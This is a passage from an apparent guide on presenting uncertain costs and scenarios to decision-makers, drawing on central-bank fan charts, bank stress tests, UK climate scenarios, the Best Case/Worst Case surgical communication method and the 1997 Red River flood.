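The Bank now sets the width of the fan from its forecast errors since 2004, leaving out the pandemic, and no longer adjusts its shape to reflect the committee's view of the risks. This makes the fan easier to defend, because anyone can compare it with the Bank's record. However, the fan no longer shows that the Bank is exploring a much larger miss on the high side than on the low side. At the end of 2027, the adverse scenario is 1.5 points above the central projection and the weaker demand scenario is only 0.4 points below it. Readers still need the fan, because the scenarios don't show how far inflation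 could be from all three paths.

Other central banks increasingly use scenarios to complement fan charts, according to *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (2026), a review in the journal of the Bank for International Settlements.

### Putting scenarios and bands on one chart

The Bank prints its fan chart and its scenarios separately. Combining them would make comparison easier, but readers may then confuse uncertainty about which conditions will occur with uncertainty about what would happen under them.

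A well-known graph in the IPCC's 2007 report has a coloured line for each emissions scenario, surrounded by a band showing how much climate models differ. *The unseen uncertainties in climate change* (McMahon, Stauffacher and Knutti, 2015) found that readers tended to notice the uncertainty in the models and overlook the uncertainty about emissions. They could conclude that scientists don't know how warm the world will get, when much of the spread depends on what governments and companies decide to do.

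Leaving out the bands creates a different risk. On 31 October 2020, the UK government announced a second lockdown for England, and its scientific advisers presented a chart of possible Covid-19 deaths that winter. It had lines from four modelling groups, and the highest line peaked at about 4,000 deaths a day, roughly four times the peak of the first wave. All the lines assumed no change in policy or behaviour. The modellers had produced them some weeks earlier, and the highest was already out of date.

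Newspapers treated the 4,000 as a forecast, although the lockdown announced at the same briefing was meant to prevent anything like it. The government later cut the top of the uncertainty band in a projection on another slide from about 1,500 deaths a day to about 1,000. On 5 November, the Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK's statistics watchdog, criticised the government for not promptly publishing the data and assumptions behind its figures, and warned that this could confuse the public and undermine confidence.

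Publishing the assumptions would have let journalists check the chart, but most viewers would never have read them. A title such as "Daily deaths if nothing changes" would have reached more people. The slide should also have included the date of the modelling, because anyone comparing the lines with the latest death figures needed it.

*Presenting Uncertain Scenarios*, a paper on simulation models, recommends giving each scenario its own spread of outcomes, because people shown a single line tend to focus on its exact numbers and overestimate the model's accuracy. For the programme, this takes two bars, one above the other:

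| Condition | 10% chance of costing less | Median | 10% chance of costing more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All main suppliers survive | $35 million | $51 million | $74 million |
| The shared supplier fails | $53 million | $77 million | $111 million |

The bars overlap between $53 million and $74 million, so the board can see that a cost of $65 million wouldn't by itself mean the supplier had failed. Writing the condition at the start of each bar keeps it with the figures if somebody copies the chart into another document.

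If the analyst can estimate the chance that the supplier will fail, she can show that chance and the possible costs in one dotplot. Suppose the chance is 20%. She draws 16 grey dots for the costs if the supplier survives and four black dots, at about $55 million, $70 million, $84 million and $107 million, for the costs if it fails. Four of the 20 dots are now above $74 million, two grey and two black. The board can see that the overall chance of exceeding $74 million has risen to about 20%, and can see how much of it comes from supplier failure. No published experiment seems to have tested this design, so it would be sensible to try it on a few colleagues first.

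### Adding the analyst's confidence

Even a carefully drawn band may leave out doubts that the analyst can't quantify, such as whether four past projects are similar to the new one. Some organisations add a label of low, medium or high confidence. Fygenson and colleagues tested how such labels affect decisions in their power shut-off experiments.

In the first experiment, 296 people saw the wind forecasts with a low-confidence label, a high-confidence label or no label. The high-confidence label rarely made a difference. With the low-confidence label, people were more likely to switch off when the chance of dangerous wind was 25%, but less likely when it was 50% or 75%.

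Part of this is sensible. If low confidence means that the true range is wider than the band, a 25% chance of dangerous wind should move towards 50%, and could pass the 35% at which switching off becomes the better choice. But a 75% chance would also move towards 50%, which is still well above 35%, so people should have switched off anyway. The label seems to have made them hesitate. With a budget, a board may likewise read "low confidence" as a reason to postpone a decision that would be right across the whole plausible range.

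When analysts can estimate how much wider the range should be, as with the engineer's uncertainty about her own median, they should widen it instead of adding a label. Labels for any remaining doubts should give the reason, such as "Low confidence: based on only four similar projects".

The other two experiments compared text with visual signs of confidence. Some people saw icons below the chart that varied in blur, transparency or colour, and others saw similar effects on the band itself. Most of these affected decisions in much the same way as text, but transparent icons and a dark "fog" around the band made people more cautious at low risks when confidence was low. The researchers used fog because blurring the band would have made it look wider. Medium confidence didn't consistently affect decisions differently from high confidence, so two levels may be enough.

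Participants associated red, yellow and green with danger more strongly than they associated the other signs with it. On a cost chart, a red band for low confidence could look like a warning that the programme will be expensive, when the analyst only means that she isn't sure. Labelling confidence in words avoids that problem, and the labels still work when someone prints the chart in black and white.

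## Using stress tests and written scenarios

In a stress test, an analyst calculates what would happen to a plan under a specified bad scenario and compares the result with a pass mark. This shows executives whether the plan would survive and what would fail first. It can also show whether the organisation could pay the costs and when its money would run out, which a chart of possible costs can't do.

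### The four steps

Suppose the five-package programme will take two years. The board will spend no more than $80 million on it and will release the money in four half-yearly instalments of $20 million. A stress test then has four steps:

1. Choose the shock. Here, the shared supplier fails after six months, which raises the programme's median cost from $51 million to $77 million.
2. Trace the effects. The analyst works out which costs rise, when the bills arrive and what else they affect.
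3. Compare the result with the pass mark. The programme must cost no more than $80 million in total and must never run out of cash.
4. Decide the response. If the plan fails, the board changes the plan, sets money aside or accepts the risk.

In this example, most of the extra cost comes in the second half-year, because the replacement supplier wants a deposit and has to redo unfinished work.

| Half-year | Ordinary cost ($ million) | Extra cost of the failure | Spent so far | Released so far |
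|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 13 | 0 | 13 | 20 |
| Second | 13 | 18 | 44 | 40 |
| Third | 13 | 4 | 61 | 60 |
| Fourth | 12 | 4 | 77 | 80 |

The programme stays within its total budget but runs out of cash about three weeks before the third instalment. A board that looked only at the $77 million would have thought the plan was safe. Bringing forward $4 million of the last instalment covers the gap at little cost.

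The board should agree the pass mark before it sees the result. Otherwise, people who want the programme can argue for an easier pass mark once they know what the programme needs to pass.

A pass also applies only to the shock tested. The $77 million is the median cost if the supplier fails, so in that situation there is still about a 45% chance that the programme will cost more than $80 million, however the board times its payments. The analyst can repeat the test with the P90 cost for the same situation, $111 million, which would leave the plan $31 million short.

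### Starting from failure

In a reverse stress test, the analyst starts with the failure and works out what would cause it. UK regulators require banks to do this for their own businesses. For the programme, failure means a cost above $80 million. If *f* is the proportion that the supplier's failure adds to costs and *w* is the proportion that higher wages and material prices add, then

total cost = 51.3 × (1 + f) × (1 + w)

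where $51.3 million is the programme's median cost before rounding. Setting the total to 80 gives the rise in wages and prices that would break the limit:

| Added by the supplier's failure | Rise in wages and prices that breaks the limit |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the supplier survives) | 56% |
| 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 4% |

A 56% rise within two years is hard to imagine, but 4% is ordinary. The plan that passed on total cost in the first test would therefore fail if the supplier went bankrupt during a period of fairly normal inflation. Testing the two shocks separately would probably not have revealed this.

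Like a premortem, a reverse stress test starts from an imagined failure, but it also shows how large each cause would have to be. Countless combinations of causes can produce a failure, so the analyst has to pick out the most plausible ones. She can also overlook a cause that isn't in the formula, such as the loss of a permit.

### How regulators test banks

In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, Barr (2025) recalls that US officials first used bank stress tests in 2009 to restore confidence in the banks during the financial crisis. Michael Barr, now a governor of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), was at the Treasury at the time. The Fed tests large banks every year by running their data and its own scenarios through its models.

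The Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* describes a severe global recession that begins when investors suddenly become unwilling to take risks. Share prices fall by about 58% in nine months. US unemployment rises from 4.5% to 10%, house prices fall by 30% and commercial property prices by 39%. Banks with large trading operations face a separate market shock, and some also face the default of their largest trading partner.

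The pass mark is a common equity tier 1 (CET1) ratio of at least 4.5%. This ratio is roughly the shareholders' money in the bank as a percentage of its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. Losses reduce the shareholders' money first, so a bank with a higher ratio can absorb more of them.

In its stress test, the Federal Reserve (2026) projected losses of nearly $708 billion at 32 banks. Their combined capital ratio fell from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%, then recovered to 12.7%, and every bank stayed above the minimum. The fall is small for such large losses, partly because banks keep earning interest and fees in a recession.

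The effects of a scenario need careful tracing because one change can both help and hurt a bank. Interest rates fell less in the 2026 scenario than in the 2025 one, which raised the banks' projected interest income but reduced the projected gains on their bonds, since existing bonds become more valuable when rates fall. The models leave out contagion, in which trouble at one large bank spreads to others. A finance team makes the same omission if it tests each department separately when one department's overrun would delay another's work.

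The Fed generally makes its scenario harsher in good times. Share prices had risen by about 41% over the previous two years, so even a 58% fall would leave them only about 41% below their level at the start of that period. A company could also make its worst case harsher after a few good years, when planners are easily tempted to soften it.

The Federal Reserve (2026) said when it announced the scenarios that they are "not forecasts and should not be interpreted as predictions". It doesn't assign a probability to the severe scenario, but it also publishes a baseline scenario, which is close to the average of outside forecasters' projections and in which unemployment never rises above 4.6%. Readers can compare the two to see how far the severe scenario departs from ordinary expectations, although the Fed says the baseline isn't its own forecast either.

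The Bank of England's 2025 test used a very different recession. The Bank's *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2025) likewise states that its scenario is not a forecast. The main UK figures come from Mortgage Solutions' *UK banks able to support economy if house prices plummet* (2025).

| | Federal Reserve, 2026 | Bank of England, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak unemployment | 10% | 8.5% |
| Fall in house prices | 30% | 28% |
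| Short-term interest rate | Falls to 0.1% | Rises to 8% |
| CET1 ratio at the start | 12.8% | 14.5% |
| Lowest CET1 ratio | 11.2% | 11% |

The British bank stress test starts with a global supply shock that pushes up inflation, so central banks raise interest rates. In the American one, inflation turns negative abroad and US rates fall almost to zero. Both are reasonable worst cases, but a bank that passes one could still be badly exposed to the other because interest rates move in opposite directions. An executive who hears that a plan "passed its stress test" should therefore ask which shock the test used.

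The Fed's results normally also help set the stress capital buffer, the extra capital each bank must hold above the minimum. In February 2026, however, the Fed voted to keep the existing buffers until 2027 so that it could first correct any faults that public comments revealed in its models. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, dissented because he wanted buffers that reflected the banks' current risks. Both positions are defensible, but the vote meant that the 2026 test would not help set the buffers.

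### When people know the test in advance

The Fed's larger dispute was over how much banks should know about the test. Banking groups sued in December 2024 for more openness and a say in the rules. In October 2025 the Fed proposed publishing its models and inviting comments on its scenarios every year.

Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, argued that banks would use details of the Fed's stress test to game it. They could move into assets whose risks the models underestimate, or make their accounts look safer on the date the test uses. They might also stop looking for risks that the models don't cover. If many banks bought the same favoured assets, the test could create a new danger to the financial system.

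In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, argued for publication. She said that secrecy makes it hard for banks to plan their capital and for the public to scrutinise the test, and that feedback would make the models more reliable. Her colleague Waller (2025), in a statement of the same title, added that openness would build confidence that the process is fair.

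The Fed's proposed design would address part of Barr's objection. For the 2026 test, banks saw the proposed scenarios in October 2025, but the test used their accounts as of 31 December, so they had about two months to adjust. According to a Federal Reserve staff memo (2025), the proposal would move the date of the accounts to 30 September. Banks would then see each year's scenario too late to change the accounts it applied to. They would still know the models, though, and could prepare for those all year.

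Campbell's *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026) reports that the Fed adopted the changes on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one, with Barr voting against. According to Bao Yilong's Chinese news report, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, banks with large trading operations will face two market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. This makes it riskier to prepare for only one shock.

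From 2028 the Fed will also average each bank's last two results when it sets the buffer. The Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without much effect on their overall level. But averaging delays the response to a new problem. If a bank's projected fall in capital grows from 3 percentage points to 5, the average in the first year is only 4.

Nobody has yet measured how much gaming the new rules will cause. Barr complained that the proposal acknowledged gaming would increase but did not estimate the effect on capital. He also calculated that three of the revised models would have raised projected capital in recent tests by about $115 billion, which would make the test easier even if no bank gamed it. According to the proposal, changes to a fourth model, which projects revenue, would largely offset this, but Barr doubted that the offset would last.

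Part of the disagreement comes from using one test both to decide how much money a bank has to hold, in which case the bank can fairly ask to know the rules, and to discover weaknesses, for which surprise is useful. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official quoted in Bao's report, would stop using the test to set capital requirements and keep it as a flexible tool for finding problems. A company can separate the two uses more easily than a regulator can. Its finance team could give every department the same published shock, so that results are comparable, and then test each one on a second shock that it hasn't seen.

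### Severe climate scenarios for the UK

A stress test needs a shock that is severe enough to be informative but still believable. Planners of flood defences or power grids can't easily invent one, because they would need to know how extreme the climate could plausibly become. The UK's standard climate projections (UKCP18) cover a range of future emissions but not every extreme event or sudden change. The UK Climate Resilience Programme's *High impact scenarios and storylines* explains that planners also wanted information about these events and changes, and notes that the pandemic had made people familiar with reasonable worst cases.

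*High-impact low-likelihood climate scenarios for risk assessment in the UK* (Arnell, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents two sets of scenarios. For the long-term set, the researchers looked for plausible causes and climate responses outside the range that scientists conventionally assume. They wrote a storyline for each scenario to explain what drives the change, and added an indicative figure for its size.

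The ranges below combine NCAS's *Climate scientists explain* with the University of Reading's *UK's worst case climate risks laid bare for lawmakers*.

| Long-term scenario | Indicative size |
|---|---|
| Much stronger global warming | Well above 4°C worldwide |
| Rapid fall in aerosols (airborne particles, many of which reflect sunlight) | Up to 0.75°C of extra warming in the UK |
| Major tropical volcanic eruption | Up to 2.5°C of cooling, for five years |
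| Stronger Arctic warming | UK winters 1.5°C colder by 2100 |
| Collapse of Atlantic Ocean circulation | 2.5–6°C of cooling in the UK |
| Rapid loss of Antarctic ice | Sea level 2.0–2.2 metres higher by 2100 |

The second set describes single months or seasons that could occur at any time. A hot month is 4–6°C above average and a cold month is 4–7°C below. A wet month has 2.5 to 3 times the average rainfall, and a dry month has only a tenth. A windy month has wind speeds 60–80% above average. These conditions could also persist for several months or switch from one extreme to another.

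These scenarios can't be ranked from best to worst, because the UK gets warmer in some and colder in others. An electricity company that prepared only for heat could fail in the colder ones.

NCAS stresses that the scenarios are not predictions and that they describe the causes of harm rather than the harm itself, so planners have to work out the effects on their own assets. Suppose a town's reservoir holds 120 days' supply and normally gains as much water as it loses. If rainfall and inflow both drop to a tenth of normal, the reservoir loses nine-tenths of a day's supply each day and lasts 133 days. The town would run out of water in the fifth month of such a drought. A real test would need a proper model of the river, but the water company could already start discussing what it would do in that month.

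The dataset *High-impact low-likelihood climate risks in the UK* (Arnell, 2026) gives planners indicators of climate risk for five of the six long-term scenarios (all except sea level rise), and the same indicators for global warming of 3°C and 4°C.

The Met Office's *High-impact low-likelihood (HILL) climate scenarios for the UK* presents its scenarios as a supplement to the standard projections. They don't have precise probabilities, so a council can't use them alone to decide how high to build a sea wall. It can design the wall for the standard projections, then check whether it would withstand a 2.2-metre rise in sea level. If the wall would fail, leaving room to raise it later may be cheap. The UK's Climate Change Committee similarly recommends that the country adapt to 2°C of warming and assess the risks at 4°C.

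### Whether scenarios change people's choices

The students who wrote worst-case scenarios for their own assignments hardly changed their forecasts. But a board uses a stress test to choose between plans, and scenarios may influence choices more than they influence forecasts.

Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) compared scenarios with forecasts in *Testing the scenario hypothesis*. Participants used a computer tool to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, with several goals to balance and great uncertainty. One version of the tool presented the future as scenarios and the other as forecasts. Both groups explored the options in much the same way, but the scenario group more often chose a robust strategy, meaning one that performs reasonably well across the whole range of futures. This seems to have been largely because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

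Whether that was an improvement depends on how likely a bad future is. Suppose one strategy earns $100 million in a normal future and $20 million in a bad one, while a more robust strategy earns $90 million and $60 million. The robust strategy has the higher average only if the chance of the bad future is above 20%. Even at a lower chance, it may be the right choice if a $20 million year would ruin the fishery. The experiment is good evidence that scenarios make people more cautious, but this helps only if they were not cautious enough before.

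In *Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2015) studied how freight transport experts judged possible infrastructure investments with the help of detailed scenarios. Using several scenarios did not make the experts less confident overall, although advocates claim that reducing overconfidence is one of the method's main benefits. Experts tended to favour an investment more after seeing it do well in a scenario and less after seeing it do badly. Using several scenarios also made them more inclined to choose flexible options.

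These are sensible reactions, but they give a lot of influence to whoever selects the scenarios. A port authority that wants a new terminal could show the board three futures with booming trade and one without. Someone with no stake in the project should therefore choose the shocks, or at least add one.

Neither study tracked the long-term results of the decisions. The participants in the fishery experiment weren't responsible for a real fishery, and the freight experts gave opinions on investments rather than committing money. The business owners who thought through scenarios before forecasting their sales did face real outcomes, but the exercise made no difference to the accuracy of their forecasts. So scenarios can shift people towards robust or flexible plans, but there is much less evidence that they improve predictions.

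### How many scenarios to show

Planners customarily present three scenarios, but many advisers distrust that number. Peter Schwartz, who ran scenario planning at Shell, warned in *The Art of the Long View* (1991) that people shown three scenarios tend to treat the middle one as the most likely. Charles Goodhart's remark about odd numbers and the UK analysts' preference for even ones reflect the same concern.

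It is plausible that people treat the middle of three scenarios as the most likely, but there is little direct evidence that they do. Simonson (1989) found that people choose a product more often when it is the middle option of a set, but choosing a product is different from judging which future is likely. Schnaars and Topol's finding that three scenarios made people more confident is more relevant, though it doesn't show that the middle scenario was the cause. Researchers do not seem to have tested whether people make different decisions when the same uncertainty is presented as two, three or four scenarios.

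The case for using four scenarios rests mostly on consultants' custom. Consultants often pick two important uncertainties, give each two outcomes and write a story for every combination. Three uncertainties would produce eight stories and four would produce 16, so the method stops at two for convenience, although more than two may matter. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) describes scenario analysis as using "a small set of distinct scenarios" and cites UK government guidance to test models under "a variety" of them, but neither phrase specifies a number.

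Presenting an even number of scenarios also doesn't solve the problem by itself, because a board shown two may plan for the midpoint. A better remedy is to tell readers how likely the scenarios are, or that nobody knows.

The number of scenarios can then depend on the decisions they affect. A scenario is worth including if it would break a different part of the plan from the others or call for a different response. For the programme, a supplier failure in the first year would exhaust the cash, while one near the end may leave too little time to find a replacement, so the board should see both. A modest rise in steel prices does not need its own scenario, because it only uses more of the budget and the cost range can already cover it. If two scenarios would lead the board to do the same thing, the analyst can keep the more severe one and move the other to an appendix.

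## Explaining the cases in person

Many board members hear the cases from a presenter and never study the paper. Doctors have a similar task when they tell a patient or a family how an operation or illness might turn out. Surgeons and researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison developed a method for this called Best Case/Worst Case. It is one of the few tested methods for explaining a best and a worst case aloud.

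### A line, a star and two stories

The original version helps a seriously ill patient choose between treatments, such as a major operation and care that aims only at comfort. It needs a pen, a sheet of paper and five steps:

1. The surgeon names the options and draws a vertical line for each.
2. She puts a star near the top of the first line for the best case and tells a short story about it. The story covers the best realistic long-term outcome, what the patient would go through to get there, and the health problems that would remain.
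3. She puts a mark near the bottom of the line for the worst case and tells a story about that.
4. She marks the most likely outcome between the two and explains why she expects it for this patient.
5. She repeats this for the other option, asks how the patient is thinking about the choice, and offers a recommendation based on the answer.

The Medical College of Wisconsin prints a script for the conversation on a pocket card. In its example of a best case, the patient has a big operation, two to four days in intensive care, another week in hospital and one to two months of rehabilitation. She eventually gets home, but she is weaker, needs more help and still needs oxygen for her lung disease. A family told only that the surgery "could go well" might imagine her returning to her old life. For the worst case, the college tells doctors to say "die" rather than "pass on" when death is possible.

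In a card for surgeons, the American Association for the Surgery of Trauma says to discuss the same variables in the best and worst cases. Otherwise a surgeon might describe the best case by whether the patient can live at home and the worst by how long she spends on a ventilator, making the two hard to compare. Someone presenting a budget makes the same mistake by giving only the cost in one case and only the completion date in the other.

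The method uses few numbers. The American College of Surgeons' *best case worst case framework for communicating bad news* recommends the method partly as a way to avoid bombarding patients with statistics. On Queensland Health's *best case, worst case* form, the doctor marks the likely scenario on a line for each of three options. The lines have no scale, so a mark close to the best case shows that the doctor is optimistic but not how optimistic.

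### Moving the star

In intensive care, a patient's outlook can change every day, so the Wisconsin team made a version that follows the patient over time. Each day, the doctors note any major event and move the star up or down if the event has changed the best case. They tell the family "what we are hoping for" and "what we are worried about". Schwarze, Zelenski and colleagues adapted this version for families who couldn't visit during the Covid-19 pandemic (*Best Case/Worst Case*, 2020). Clinicians sent them a photograph of the chart and talked them through it by telephone.

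The chart also has an oval for the most likely outcome, but doctors discuss it only when the family asks or a decision depends on it. Waiting may be kind to a family taking in bad news, whereas a board that has to approve a definite sum always needs the median.

Daily updates can make bad news less of a shock. A nurse at one hospital said that families were less surprised when doctors proposed a tracheostomy, a breathing tube through the neck, because they had heard it mentioned every day as a possibility. Regular updates could do the same for a budget. If bad ground on one package raises the programme's best case from $35 million to $40 million, the analyst can report the increase at the next meeting, before anyone has to ask for more money. Ministers needed a similar update in February 2020, because their worst case had become much more likely but kept the same label.

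### Results from surgery and kidney care

The first trial compared surgeons' conversations with patients before and after the surgeons learned the method. According to NEJM Journal Watch, it involved 32 patients aged 68 to 95, of whom 12 spoke to a surgeon before the training and 20 afterwards. Researchers scored transcripts on a standard scale of shared decision-making, and the median score rose from 41% to 74%. Journal Watch's commentator thought the study was far too small to put much confidence in these numbers. The scores also measure only how the surgeons talked, not whether patients understood their prospects better or made choices that suited them.

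Becker's Hospital Review's *Best-case, worst-case discussions could help patients understand surgery risks* reports that the researchers trained 25 surgeons in the method. Three months later, 79% of them said it was better than their usual approach and 71% endorsed using it. However, the demand experiment showed that approval is weak evidence that a method works.

Researchers have since adapted the method for liver disease, cancer in older people and kidney failure. *Communicating health risk in chronic kidney disease*, a review, reports favourable results from a small pilot with older adults deciding whether to start dialysis. A larger randomised trial followed. According to its protocol, *Best Case/Worst Case* (2022), it tests whether training kidney specialists in the method affects their patients' quality of life, the quality of communication and how many patients receive palliative care,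 which aims to relieve symptoms and distress. The trial's registry entry, *A Communication Tool to Assist Older Adults Facing Dialysis Choices*, lists 407 participants and a completion date of February 2026. The researchers do not appear to have published the results yet.

### The intensive-care trial

The largest trial took place in trauma intensive-care units at eight US hospitals. The hospitals started using the method at different times, in random order, so the researchers can compare each hospital before and after training while accounting for changes that affected all of them.

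The trial directory Syfrah (2023) lists a target of 1,500 family members for the surveys. The main outcome is the family's rating of communication from 0 to 10, within about a week of the patient's admission. UC Davis' *A Randomized Clinical Trial of Scenario Planning for Older Adults* lists two other aims, shortening stays in intensive care and reducing clinicians' moral distress (distress from giving care they believe is wrong for the patient).

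The researchers finished collecting the family ratings in August 2025, but the study runs until the end of December 2026 and no patient or family results seem to be public. Even a good result on the main outcome would not show that families understood the prognosis, because a family can misunderstand it and still rate the conversation highly.

For now, the best evidence is about whether hospitals can use the method. *Best Case/Worst Case Communication Tool for Trauma Intensive Care Units* (Fritz, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) describes how the eight hospitals put it into practice. The team trained 208 senior doctors and fellows (doctors in specialist training), and estimated that the method reached 1,354 of 1,849 eligible patients, or 73%. That figure may be too high, because the team calculated it from how often a patient had an up-to-date chart, and staff could fill in a chart without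 showing it to the family.

The team also scored each hospital out of 10 for completing the chart during ward rounds and for explaining it to families:

| Hospital | Average share of patients with an up-to-date chart | Completed on rounds | Explained to families |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 100% | 10 | 5 |
| C | 99% | 10 | 9 |
| K | 85% | 4 | 4.5 |
| T | 68% | 2 | 6 |
| S | 66% | 3 | 4 |
| D | 60% | 7.25 | 4.5 |
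| A | 57% | 6 | 6 |
| J | 45% | 6 | 5.75 |

Hospital V had an up-to-date chart for every eligible patient but scored only 5 for explaining it. Hospital C was the only one to score above 6. The scores are the team's own judgements, based on field notes, but the gap between producing charts and explaining them is plausible. Similarly, an organisation can put three cases in every budget paper without anyone discussing them.

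In interviews with 48 clinicians, staff said that the method helped families understand how serious an injury was and helped the team give them a consistent message. The study's only evidence of benefit is what clinicians reported. The researchers had no direct access to families' experiences, partly because they struggled to identify which families had received the explanation.

Twelve months later, seven of the eight hospitals had stopped using the chart, and only Hospital C still used it routinely. Four of the seven said their clinicians still talked to families in terms of a best case and a worst case.

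### What went wrong in the hospitals

Some clinicians took "best" to mean the choice they approved of, and said the best case was for the family to move the patient to comfort care. The trainers corrected this by defining the best case as the most favourable plausible outcome of the patient's *current* treatment. A director who dislikes a programme could similarly say the best case is to cancel it. The presenter can avoid this confusion by saying "the best case if we go ahead" and treating cancellation as a separate option with its own line.

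Clinicians also feared that families would hear the best case as a promise and hold them to it. Fritz and colleagues report this fear but don't describe an instance of it happening. The danger may be greater with budgets, because a finance director can turn a best case into a target. Describing the best case as "what we are hoping for" makes it harder to mistake for a commitment, and giving a probability, such as "a 10% chance of costing less than $35 million", makes it harder still.

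Time was another barrier, especially when units were busy. Clinicians said the method took one to two minutes per patient, so a unit with 21 patients would need 21 to 42 minutes a day. A senior doctor with that many patients skipped it and resumed the next day, when the unit was quieter. Staff tended to treat it as paperwork on top of patient care. A board that oversees 21 programmes would have the same problem, so the presenter should save the full stories for programmes that need a decision or whose best or worst case has changed.

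Other clinicians thought they already communicated well enough. They filled in the chart as a formality, saw little change in their conversations with families and concluded it was useless. The most successful hospitals had dedicated staff to support the method and fewer senior doctors taking turns leading rounds. A finance team could copy this by making one person responsible for the explanation at every meeting.

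### Two lines for a board

A separate line for each option is the part of the original method that carries over most easily. Suppose the board is deciding whether to pay for a backup supplier for all five packages. The shared supplier has a 20% chance of failing, and a failure would raise every cost by half. A backup costs $2.5 million and would prevent the entire increase.

| Option | 10% chance of costing less | Median | 10% chance of costing more |
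|---|---|---|---|
| Shared supplier only | $37 million | $55 million | $86 million |
| Shared supplier and backup | $38 million | $54 million | $77 million |

The backup hardly changes the best and typical cases, but it lowers the worst case by $9 million. A presenter could introduce the first option like this:

> If we rely on one supplier, we hope that all five packages run smoothly and the programme costs about $37 million. We worry that the supplier will fail after six months, that its replacement will have to redo some of the work, and that the cost will reach $86 million. There is a 10% chance of spending less than $37 million, an even chance of spending more than $55 million, and a 10% chance of spending more than $86 million.

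She would then cover the same points for the second option. The story about the supplier is fair because the supplier fails in about 70% of the outcomes above $86 million. If most of those outcomes came from rising wages instead, the story would draw the board's attention to the wrong risk.

A presenter should adapt the medical method by adding a dollar scale to the lines and percentages to the stories, because a board has to approve an amount. The word "hoping" also makes sense only if everyone wants the same outcome. That is usually true at a bedside, but a director whose own project would receive any unspent money may hope for a different outcome from the programme's manager. The manager also wants approval, so she may describe the good outcome more vividly than the bad one. Someone from finance could tell both stories instead.

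Nobody seems to have tested the method on boards. The experiments with students suggest that a project's own team will discount the bad story, while outsiders may take it for the likely outcome. This is another reason to give the probabilities at the same time as the stories.

### Asking people to explain it back

After explaining the cases, a presenter can ask listeners to describe what they heard in their own words, which doctors call "teach-back". The research review *Improving communication of prognostic uncertainty in advanced illness* lists checking understanding among the ways to communicate an uncertain prognosis. *Bridging the communication gap in foregut cancer* cites a study by Fritz and others of patients with rectal cancer, in which surgeons explained the options and trade-offs but rarely confirmed that patients had understood. Some patients were unsure why the surgeon had recommended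 a treatment.

That is evidence that the check is needed, but not that it improves decisions. For ranges, the case for the check rests on the temperature and nursing experiments, where people misread a range even after hearing or reading an explanation. A presenter therefore can't assume that a clear explanation was enough.

People can also repeat a definition without being able to use it, or use a range that they can't define, so the check below tests both abilities. It uses the programme's figures of $35 million, $51 million and $74 million, which assume that all the main suppliers stay in business.

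| Question | Good answer | Wrong answers to listen for |
|---|---|---|
| What do the $35 million and the $74 million describe? | Low and high figures for the uncertain cost of one programme | "The basic version and the full version", or "two suppliers' bids" |
| How likely is it to cost more than $74 million? | 10%, if the main suppliers survive | "It can't, that's the worst case", or "about fifty-fifty" |
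| If we approve $51 million, how likely are we to need more? | 50% | "Not very, because that's the typical cost" |
| What do these figures leave out? | The failure of a main supplier | "Nothing, that's why there's a range" |
| If it ends up costing $78 million, was the estimate wrong? | One result can't settle that, because there was a 10% chance of going above $74 million | "Yes, it was outside the range", or "No, a range can never be wrong" |

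The second wrong answer to the last question is easy to miss because it sounds sophisticated. Someone who gives it cannot hold an analyst to account. If only four of ten similar 80% ranges contained the actual cost, the board would have good reason to complain.

Senior people may dislike being quizzed, so the presenter can frame the question as a check on her own explanation: "I'd like to check that I put that clearly. How would you describe these figures to your department?" This is especially useful with whoever will brief a minister or chief executive next, because the decision-maker will hear that person's version.

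Asking only one person isn't enough. If 36% of a board misread the range, as people did with the temperature bracket, a director chosen at random would still have a 64% chance of reading it correctly, and once she had answered aloud, the others could agree with her. A short written poll before the discussion records each director's reading before they hear anyone else's. If time is limited, two of the questions are enough, and the second and third are the most useful for a board about to set a budget.

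When somebody gives a wrong answer, the presenter should explain the figure differently, since repeating the original explanation is unlikely to help. She should then ask a new question about it, such as what the chance is of staying *below* $74 million. If a chart caused the confusion, she can replace it with a sentence, which worked for the temperature forecasts. If several directors make the same mistake, she should correct the paper before it goes to anyone else.

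## Turning three cases into one plan

A board that understands all three cases still has to approve one budget and sign one set of contracts. Each case helps with a different part of that decision. The typical case sets the base plan, including the schedule and the number of staff. The worst case shows how much money to hold in reserve and what to protect. The best case shows what the board could add, or how much money it could release, if costs stay low.

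Planners often commit to the typical case and add a small margin. Officials in North Dakota did this before a 1997 flood, and the margin was too small.

### The 1997 Red River flood

In February 1997, the US National Weather Service issued two estimates of the Red River's spring peak at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, on the opposite bank. The estimates were 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell and 49 feet if a normal amount fell. In April the river broke through the levees and peaked at 54.35 feet. The National Weather Service (1998) put the damage in and around the two cities at $3.6 billion.

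Guidance for analysts often uses this flood as a warning. The Analysts' Uncertainty Toolkit says the levees could hold 51 feet, the forecast had a margin of error of 9 feet either way, and publishing that margin could have prevented billions of dollars of damage. The 9-foot figure comes from a book by forecaster Nate Silver, according to *The Signal and the Noise*, a Graph Paper Diaries blog post about the book. The official records support only part of this account.

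Silver gave the height of the levees as 51 feet in his book, as quoted by Chicago magazine, but as 52 feet in a newspaper article that Curry (2012) reproduces in part in *the weatherman is not a moron*. The National Research Council's *Communicating Uncertainties in Weather and Climate Information* (2003) reports that officials added a 3-foot buffer to the forecast and prepared for 52 feet. The levees failed when the river was between 51.6 and 53 feet, according to the National Weather Service timetable of the flood.

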